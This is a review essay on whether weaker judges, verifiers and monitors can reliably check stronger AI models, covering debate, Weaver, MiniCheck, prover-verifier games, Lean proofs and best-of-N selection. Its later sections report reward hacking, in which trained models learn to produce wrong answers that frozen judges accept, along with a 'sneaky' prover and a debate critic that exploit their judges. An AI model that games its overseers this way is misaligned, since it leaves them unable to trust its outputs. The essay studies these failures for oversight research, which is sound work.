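
### Do people make better judges than models?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues used claims about ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

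The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This is good evidence that people who read a debate improved on their first answers, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Accuracy after debate was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People's confidence did help identify correct answers, though. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 75% of judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

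The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest judge, fell from 72% to 47.5%, no better than random guessing.

Most of the AI judges started out far more accurate than the people, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told models to hold a true belief about the subject in half the trials and a false one in the rest. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while Claude Sonnet 4 still gained nothing. But a model told to believe something may just be following the instruction, which is different from a person changing their mind.

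The difference in questions may explain why critics helped some weak judges in the first study while debate harmed others in the second. A judge can work through a counterexample to a program step by step, but it can't use a short debate to check whether scientists have raised safety concerns about mirror life. If it can't already answer that question, it has to go by which side sounds more convincing. The first study also let critics agree with a correct solution, whereas the second always gave the judge a well-argued case for the false statement.

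Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. But in panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

### Combining many weak verifiers

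Verifiers with different weaknesses may be more accurate together than any one alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method for combining them. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general academic questions. Then 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored every answer, and Weaver chose the one with the best combined score.

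Simply averaging the scores works badly because some verifiers are much better than others. An average of ten highly ranked reward models chose a correct answer 69.1% of the time, barely more often than taking Llama's first answer (68.4%). The top-ranked reward model did better alone, at 72.7%.

With plenty of graded answers, the researchers could measure each verifier's accuracy and weight its votes accordingly. Weaver instead infers accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. It first converts every score into a vote to approve or reject, and drops verifiers whose votes carry too little information. If the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that verifiers i and j both approve an answer is

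$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ approve}) = p\,\alpha_i\alpha_j + (1-p)\,\beta_i\beta_j$$

Here p is the share of answers that are correct, α is the share of correct answers that a verifier approves, and β is the share of wrong answers that it approves. The researchers estimate p by grading the answers to about 1% of the questions (5 to 10). They count the left-hand side from the votes. Each verifier's overall approval rate equals pα + (1 − p)β, which gives another equation, and a computer searches for the values of α and β that come closest to satisfying all the equations.

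Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, are each as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If their mistakes are unrelated and all three are better than guessing, the only accuracies that fit these figures are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C.

The system can then combine the votes using Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and B and C approve an answer that A rejects. A's rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1/9, B's approval multiplies them by 4, and C's by 1.5. The odds are therefore 2 to 3, so the answer has only a 40% chance of being correct, even though a majority vote would accept it.

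Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for taking Llama's most common answer. The highest possible score was 91.9%, the share of questions on which at least one of the 100 answers was correct.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated. If two verifiers share a bias, the calculation treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy and gives both too much weight. The gains shrank as the researchers added verifiers, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard questions. They also explored fitting separate weights for questions of different difficulty, measured by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. An operator without graded answers would have to estimate that ratio some other way.

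In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and all the verifiers had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Weaver raised accuracy from 57.2% with majority voting to 70.0%, 1.6 points below majority voting with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this weak-to-strong verification. But the verifiers chose among the small model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that they could check the larger model's answers.

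The researchers also trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores, then used it to choose among the 70-billion-parameter Llama's answers. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the compute. But the small model was trained on 80% of the data for the same task, so the result doesn't show how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of questions. It also learned from much larger verifiers, which an overseer would need to have already.

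Choosing the best of many answers is also easier than deciding whether a particular answer is wrong. A verifier that scores every answer too generously can still pick the right one if it ranks them correctly. Selection works only if the target model is sometimes right. On AIMO 2024, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Llama produced so few correct answers that Weaver had trouble finding them.

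### Giving the verifier evidence

A verifier can't learn a missing fact from a critique unless it has some reason to trust the critic. Documents are often a better source. An overseer seldom has expert answers like those that helped the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study, but may well have the report the target was summarising or the search results it used.

The checker then has to decide whether the document supports the claim, which depends more on careful reading than on knowledge. For instance, to check the claim "The bridge opened in 1932, two years late", it may have to find the opening date in one sentence and the original schedule in another, then compare them.

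In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small models to check whether a document supports a claim. They used GPT-4 to generate training examples in which a claim needed support from several sentences, then removed one of those sentences from some examples so that the claim was no longer supported. Their best checker, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

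A successor, *FactCG* (Lei and colleagues, 2025), trained a checker on examples that link facts from different parts of a document in longer chains. The checker did better than GPT-4o on the same collection despite being far smaller. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models now, but these results still show that a much smaller checker can match a capable general model at a task that consists mostly of reading.

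Such a checker tests whether documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true. It will approve a claim that repeats an error in the document, and it will flag a true claim as unsupported if the search missed the relevant document. It also helps little when the target's answer is a long original argument, since the conclusion may not appear in any document.

For programs, the evidence usually comes from running tests, but the tests may not match what the user asked for. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the debaters' arguments exposed places where the tests and the written instructions disagreed. The researchers then produced a corrected version of the benchmark.

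### Training the target to be easier to check

The stronger model can also help by writing solutions that a weaker model can follow. But Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right could make its written solutions harder to check.

The OpenAI researchers therefore trained a small verifier alongside the model that wrote the solutions, which they called the prover. In each round, the verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The researchers then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" role rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and the "sneaky" role rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier rated the same way. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles, so it had to learn to recognise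 the kinds of wrong solution that the previous verifier had missed.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that the solutions had become clearer in general, and had not just gained features that one model happened to score highly.

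However, the same people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so a model that learns to write convincingly can also make wrong answers convincing. The method also needs problems with known answers, because researchers must know which prover's role each solution fits. Elasky and colleagues note that it optimises the legibility of the reasoning rather than the truth of the conclusion.

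### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can be written so explicitly that checking it takes no mathematical ability. Most projects that write proofs this way now use Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that if a proof passes, nobody has to read it to know that it proves its statement.

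A proof assistant's kernel can't find even a simple proof by itself, so the capability gap between it and a model that proves new theorems is about as wide as possible. Yet, barring bugs in the kernel, it rejects every invalid proof, whichever model wrote it. For this to work, the prover has to spell out steps that a mathematician would accept without comment.

People used to write formal proofs only for results they were willing to spend years translating. AI models now do much of the translation. A complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in September 2026. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes another project, in which AI agents wrote all of the Lean code for a theorem behind a landmark result in computer science.

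The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem. A statement can also assume something impossible, such as that a whole number is both even and odd. Anything follows from such an assumption, so the kernel would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem.

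In the computer science project, an author of one of the original papers joined the team to audit the main theorem and every definition it relied on, down to Lean's basic building blocks. They looked for conclusions weaker than intended and assumptions that shouldn't have been there. Automatic checks also confirmed that the finished proof had no unproven steps and depended only on three standard axioms. Without these checks, a prover could assume whatever it couldn't prove.

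The same question of meaning arose over a much more famous problem in October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and proving that it exists is the first part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 and at first showed the proof only to five physicists, as Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*. According to Lausson, the written proof is 1,147 pages long. There was also a version in Lean.

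In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the five experts were checking that the definitions and statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also comparing the Lean version with the written proof. They didn't need to check the logic of the Lean version line by line.

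Douglas and colleagues reported on November 25 that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, another fault that no proof checker could have detected.

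With a formal proof, people therefore need to read the statement and its definitions instead of the argument. These are usually much shorter, but checking them can still require the best experts in the field, and it took this committee about a month from the announcement. The method also works only when someone can write down exactly what a correct answer would be. Mathematicians can do this for a theorem, and programmers can sometimes do it for software, but nobody has a formal definition of sound medical advice or a fair summary.

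## Does the checker hold up when the stronger model is trained against it?

For advice, summaries and other work without a formal test, developers often use a verifier's score to choose which answers to keep or which behavior to reinforce. Both uses favor answers that score well, including some that score well only because the verifier misjudged them. Researchers usually measure the catch rate on the target's answers before the score is used in either way, so that rate may no longer apply afterward.

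### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose the earlier checker, which catches 80% of wrong answers and approves 90% of correct ones, is used on a hard question that the target gets right 10% of the time. The target keeps trying until the checker approves an answer. Each attempt has a 9% chance of being correct and approved, and an 18% chance of being wrong and approved, so two-thirds of the approved answers are wrong. With at most two attempts, the system returns a correct answer about 16% of the time, close to the 19% that a perfect checker would allow. With 20 attempts it reaches 33% and can't go higher, while a perfect checker would allow 88%. Iyengar shows that, in general, an imperfect checker does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, but its false approvals limit the success rate when there are many.

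Other systems generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse this by treating an answer's true quality G and its score P as normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. Quality then splits into a part that the score reflects and a part Z that it misses:

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

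The system chooses by P alone, so Z averages zero in the chosen answer, and the expected quality of that answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big]$$

A perfect checker has ρ = 1, so an imperfect one gets exactly the fraction ρ of the perfect checker's gain, for any N. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) derives the same result for video generation models.

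The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. A checker with ρ = 0.5 gains half of that, 0.88. In a simulation with 4,096 answers, such a checker got 50.2% of a perfect checker's gain. Generating more answers can make up the difference, but the number needed rises quickly. The checker with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 answers to match a perfect checker's choice among 4, and roughly 2,800 to match its choice among 16.

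In this model the checker's errors are pure noise, so extra answers always help a little, but real checkers' errors have patterns. Reddy M and Karmakar also had a crude learned checker choose among short programs in a language with six instructions. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen program's true quality rose until there were about 500 and then fell. At 2,048 candidates, the chosen program passed 10% of its test cases on average, compared with 83% when the researchers chose by running the programs instead. A pool that large probably contains a program with the features the checker overrates most.

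The decline doesn't always happen. In a richer language, the quality of a weak checker's choices levelled off, and a stronger checker's choices kept improving up to 4,096 candidates. But the weak checker's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, and its choices reached only 32% of the quality of a perfect checker's, less than the formula predicted.

Measuring the correlation across different questions can also mislead an operator. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which four answers to one question have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same top score. The judge then has to choose at random, so the expected quality of its choice is 0.74, even if its scores separate easy questions from hard ones very well.

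### When the score becomes the reward

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the target itself. In a common version, the target writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the judge approves some kind of wrong answer, the target starts to give that kind more often. The judge then catches a smaller share of the target's wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.

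Random mistakes do much less damage. A judge with catch rate C and false-alarm rate F rewards correct answers with probability 1 − F and wrong ones with probability 1 − C, so correct answers earn more on average, by C − F. For the checker above, this difference is 0.7, so training gets 70% of the signal a perfect judge would provide. *Checking the Checkers* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another experiment covered by the review, the checker approved a kind of wrong answer that the model could easily produce, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

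Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, points out that a judge's approval rate can't exceed the target's accuracy by more than the target's error rate. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that prevented it from reasoning first. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When models could reason, and started with 76 to 88% accuracy, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after training. A highly accurate target therefore leaves little room for a judge to wrongly approve answers on ordinary questions, but much more on questions near the limit of the target's ability, where overseers most need a judge.

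### Is it the judge or the gap?

Wang tested what determines how quickly and how badly a judge is fooled. He trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K school math problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no answer key, and the reward was based on how strongly they favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The judges themselves were not trained.

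With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any stage.

This judge looked good before training, with an AUROC of 0.844, about the same as the 0.849 that Xiao and colleagues' checker reached on Llama's exam answers. The table shows results for the seven judges that Wang used with the smaller model. He set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The final catch rate is the average over training steps 101 to 150, and the accuracy is from step 150.

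| Judge | AUROC before training | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Trained model's accuracy (33% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 55% | 1% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 57% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 55% | 9% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 72% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 74% | 14% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 84% | 53% | 33% |

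The Qwen2.5-3B judge's catch rate fell to half its original value after about 26 training steps, during which the stronger model wrote fewer than 1,700 answers.

The answers that the judges wrongly accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model calculated the three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Wang examined 220 such answers and found that the first error was an incorrect setup in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54.

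To measure how much the judges had contributed to these results, Wang repeated the training with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had prevented a real improvement. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points could be chance, so we can't infer much about the judges from its failure to improve. But its accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps with correct rewards, so the training method alone doesn't explain the falls in the table.

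Judges with a higher initial AUROC tended to lose a smaller share of their catch rate. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 across the 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Initial AUROC is only a rough guide, though. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B started with almost equal AUROCs, but Llama lost 67% of its catch rate and Qwen lost 82%.

In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over the model being trained lost half of its catch rate sooner. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet it reached that point 3.5 times sooner. In the second, the judge with the larger lead took 19 steps to lose half of its catch rate, and the other judge took 37. Both results go against the rival view, which the Elo model of Engels and colleagues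 might suggest, that a judge with a larger lead should last longer.

Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question. Wang calculates the gap from the judge's AUROC, so for any one trained model the two measures rank the judges in the same order. Only a comparison between two very small models can separate the explanations, and the two measures' correlations with the lost catch rate were not clearly different. The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and all the problems came from one set. Most of the judges were larger than the model they trained and still failed this quickly, which is the most worrying result for a weak overseer.

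### A judge weaker than the model it trains

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to overseeing a stronger model. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below the judge's score and soon passed it.

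In ordinary training from AI feedback, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. This led to reward hacking. The reward kept rising, but the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the judge's votes became less and less related to whether the answers were correct.

In debate training, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the share of votes against the solution. Both copies learned from the results. Earlier studies mostly used debate to help a judge assess finished answers, whereas here it was used to train the model that wrote them. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the accuracy gap between training with ordinary AI feedback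 and training with an answer key.

The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The result also comes from only four debate runs, three ordinary ones and one with the answer key.

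Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Under ordinary AI feedback, the model learned to exploit the weaker judge sooner. Debate worked better, though not as well as it had with the stronger judge. Letting the solver reply to the criticism raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the stronger judge, where the reply had made no difference.

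Debate can also teach the critic to exploit the judge. When the researchers set no word limit, the critic eventually won almost every debate, so they capped its criticisms at 50 to 150 words. Even with the cap, the critic rarely admitted that a solution was correct late in training, although it was instructed to. With the weakened judge, many of its objections were false. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

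Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to assess one, and making the model write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### Which of a judge's mistakes spread to new questions?

Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones much better than rewards from the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few exploitable training problems could have a wide effect.

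Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that this is more limited with factual questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short questions or say "I don't know". When a judge approved a particular wrong answer, the model mostly learned it for that question alone, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to other questions. This makes sense because a wrong birthplace for one person is no use in a question about another, whereas a plausible style of solution fits many mathematics problems.

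When a judge tended to reject answers in a whole category, the trained models learned to refuse questions in that category. One judge, about the same size as the trained models, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it gave the right answer 94% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the capitals.

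The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate looked the same as those of a model trained with equally frequent random rejections, so an operator who watched only these averages would have missed the loss. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss because the judges doubted the same answers.

### Repairing the judge

Voting doesn't solve the problem of false approvals either. After Zhou trained his model on its own verdicts, he showed its wrong answers to judges from three model families. All three approved 55% of them, up from 44% before the training.

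Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution with the target's answer in view, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems the target got wrong, because the target had to answer without reasoning. A weaker judge that relied on its own solutions would not reward the target for correctly solving problems that the judge got wrong.

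A checker can also keep learning while the stronger model trains. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using a simple learned checker as the reward. They measured the programs' true score by running their tests. With a frozen checker, the true score peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06, while the checker's score for the programs rose to 0.62. In a second run, the researchers tested 10% of the model's programs and retrained the checker on the results every 25 steps. The true score ended at 0.40, compared with 0.46 when every program's reward came from its tests. When they retrained the checker on another language model's verdicts instead of test results, the true score was 0.29.

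These figures come from one run of each kind, with a deliberately crude checker. They suggest that an overseer needs to establish the truth about only a sample of the target's answers, but has to keep sampling its current answers. If the target is much more capable than its overseers, it may be hard to establish the truth even for that sample.

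## What can a weaker monitor be relied on to do?

A weaker model can be a useful monitor even when its individual verdicts are unreliable. Its easiest job is choosing which answers people should read, because it only has to rank wrong answers higher, on average, than a random ordering would.

### Choosing which answers people read

Suppose a target gives 10,000 answers and is right 97% of the time, so 300 answers are wrong. Reviewers have time to read 5% of the answers, or 500. If they chose those at random, they would find about 15 of the errors. The checker from the earlier base-rate example, which catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones, would flag 1,210 answers. If the reviewers read 500 of those at random, they would find about 99 errors, which is 33% of the total rather than the 80% that the checker flagged.

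If the checker gives graded scores, reviewers can start with the most doubtful answers. The table assumes that the scores of wrong and correct answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that reviewers recognise every error they read.

| AUROC of the checker | Errors found in 500 reviews | Errors left | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random order) | 15 | 285 | 97.2% |
| 0.65 | 39 | 261 | 97.4% |
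| 0.75 | 68 | 232 | 97.7% |
| 0.85 | 116 | 184 | 98.2% |
| 0.95 | 203 | 97 | 99.0% |

Llama 2's confidence achieved an AUROC of about 0.65 on GPT-4's answers, and the trained Qwen3-8B checker achieved about 0.85 on Llama3-70B's. At 0.85, reviewers find almost eight times as many errors as they would by reading answers at random, but they still miss most of them. Reviewers may also fail to recognise errors in the answers they read. If they recognise only half, they remove 58 errors instead of 116.

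When errors are common, the main limit on catching them is the reviewers' time. If the target were right 70% of the time, about 456 of the 500 answers the same checker sent for review would be wrong. About 2,544 wrong answers would go unreviewed, compared with 2,500 for a perfect checker.

Reviewers who read only the most doubtful answers never learn how many errors the checker missed. To estimate this, they could use 100 of their 500 reviews on a random sample of the other answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, they would then miss about 11 errors they would otherwise have found. One batch of 100 would contain only about two errors, too few for a reliable estimate, but 20 batches would narrow the estimated error rate among the unflagged answers to roughly 1.4 to 2.7%.

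### Withholding doubtful answers

An operator who releases answers that nobody has read needs more from the checker. If no more than 1% of released answers may be wrong, the operator has to set the checker's threshold using answers that experts have already marked.

Suppose experts mark 2,000 of the target's answers to typical questions and find 200 errors. The operator starts with a strict threshold, which releases only the answers with the lowest error scores, and loosens it in steps. At one step, the threshold releases 1,200 answers, 6 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, and its upper 95% confidence limit is just under 1%, so the threshold passes. The next step releases 1,500 answers, 12 of them wrong. The observed rate is still below 1%, at 0.8%, but its upper limit is 1.3%, so the operator goes back to the previous threshold.

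The operator should stop at the first failure, because picking the best-looking result from many thresholds would favor one that did well by luck. Enough answers must also pass the first threshold to allow a test. Even if every released answer is correct, it takes about 300 to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

In this example, the operator withholds 194 of the 200 wrong answers, but also 606 correct ones. Suppose the developer then replaces the target with a better model, which is wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%. Its errors are harder to spot, so at the same threshold the checker catches 60% of wrong answers instead of 97%. It also accepts 75% of correct answers instead of 66%. These figures are invented, but both rates change in the same direction as in the 15-model comparison of verifiers.

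Of 2,000 answers from the new model, 100 are wrong, and 40 of those pass the threshold along with 1,425 correct ones. The error rate among released answers is 2.7%, more than five times the earlier rate, even though the new model makes half as many mistakes. Halving the mistakes would have offset a rise in the share of errors missed from 3% to about 6%, but that share rose to 40%.

The operator therefore has to set the threshold again, using marked answers from the new model. Until there are enough of them, the operator can either keep the old model in service or have people review the new one's answers. A change in the questions users ask can cause the same problem, even if the model stays the same.

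### Expert labels and the factor of two

Sometimes an operator only needs to know how often a model is right, not which answers are wrong. A judge's individual mistakes matter less here if they average out, but a judge also has a consistent bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) defines this bias as the difference between the share of answers the judge approves and the share that is correct. A judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time can over- or underestimate a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, ranking them reliably would require more than 99% of the verdicts on every model to be right.

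A weak judge can even rank models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge's answers serve as the answer key, and every model correctly answers every question the judge does. The models' scores then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

The usual remedy is to have experts mark a random sample and use it to correct the judge. If s̄ is the share of the sample that the experts find correct, and J̄ is the share of answers that the judge approves, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

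$$\hat b = \bar s + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}})$$

where λ is a weight that depends on how informative the judge is. For example, suppose experts find 91% of 500 sampled answers correct. The judge approves 82% of the same sample but only 80% of all 100,000 answers, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls from 91% to 90%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, building the judge's error rates into the estimate.

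Dorner, Nastl and Hardt asked how many expert labels this can save. They proved that with unlimited free verdicts, the best possible unbiased estimate is as precise as one based on

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many expert labels and no judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time but no more often than the target's answers. In that case τ is at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

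The result applies when each verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect" and experts mark a random sample. It assumes nothing is known in advance about the judge's bias on the new model. A similar limit holds for the standard correction when the judge gives graded scores.

A checker that approves every answer helps explain the condition on the judge. If the target is 90% accurate, this checker is also right 90% of the time, though its verdicts carry no information. A real judge with 90% accuracy makes as many mistakes as the target. The best case for estimating accuracy is that the judge catches every wrong answer and also flags an equal number of correct ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, and experts still have to mark enough answers to measure that proportion. Here ρ² is 0.44 and τ is 1.8, so 500 labels give as precise an estimate as 900 would without the judge. In the worst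 case, all the judge's mistakes are missed errors, which means it approves every answer too.

In practice, the savings can be smaller. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others, and the best achievable τ was often far below 2. It exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the generation of model. Estimating an accuracy of about 95% to within one point takes roughly 1,800 expert labels, so a judge that meets the theorem's condition can't reduce that number below about 900.

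The limit on how many labels a judge can save depends on how well it checks answers, which isn't the same as its general ability. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the target, the limit rises to 2/ε. The trained Qwen3-8B checker was wrong on 18% of its verdicts about Llama3-70B, and Llama3-70B was wrong on 22% of the questions, so the limit for that pair is about 2.4. A weak judge could save far more labels on a task where checking is much easier than solving.

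### Has the model changed?

An operator may care less about a model's exact score than about whether the latest update made it worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that the judge needn't be more capable than the model to detect such a change. If the same judge rates both versions with the same biases, the biases cancel out when the ratings are compared.

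Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on medical advice that was partly harmful, then asked them questions about other subjects. Some questions tested whether a model would turn down resources it didn't need for its task. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model classified the replies. As a check, he compared two sets of replies from the same model, which differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the method could reliably detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the trait. The Llama model caused only 2 to 16% of the noise in the main comparisons, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

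The judge was much larger than the models it rated, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about weaker judges. The claim also needs qualifying, because a judge's flags can understate changes in the failure rate. With catch rate C, false-alarm rate F and true failure rate e, the judge flags a share F + (C − F)e of the replies. If C and F stay the same, a change in e changes that share by only C − F times as much. For a judge that catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good replies, a 10-point rise in the failure rate raises the share flagged by only 7 points.

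The larger risk is that C itself changes, as when Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate fell from 68% on a weak target to 17% on a strong one. If both targets had been wrong 30% of the time and Qwen had flagged 5% of each target's correct answers, it would have flagged 24% of the weak target's answers and 9% of the strong target's. An operator would have wrongly concluded that the strong target was much more accurate. Kaplan's method is therefore better suited to fine-tuned versions of one model than to a new generation, whose failures may be harder to recognise.

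The result also depends on whether the operator switches on the model's step-by-step reasoning. After training in which three-quarters of the medical advice was harmful, the 9-billion-parameter model's score for declining unneeded resources fell by 30 points with reasoning off and by about 1 point with reasoning on, which is within the noise. A better judge would not have removed this difference, because most of the replies with reasoning really were acceptable.

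### Older models judging newer ones

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether older models can predict how well newer models will do on hard questions from the way the newer models solve easy ones. An older model, acting as judge, reads two correct solutions to the same problem and tries to identify which came from the more capable model. Each judge was one of the three strongest models from the previous half-year. The researchers first measured how the judge's choices related to the known abilities of older models, then used that relationship to estimate each new model's ability on the same scale.

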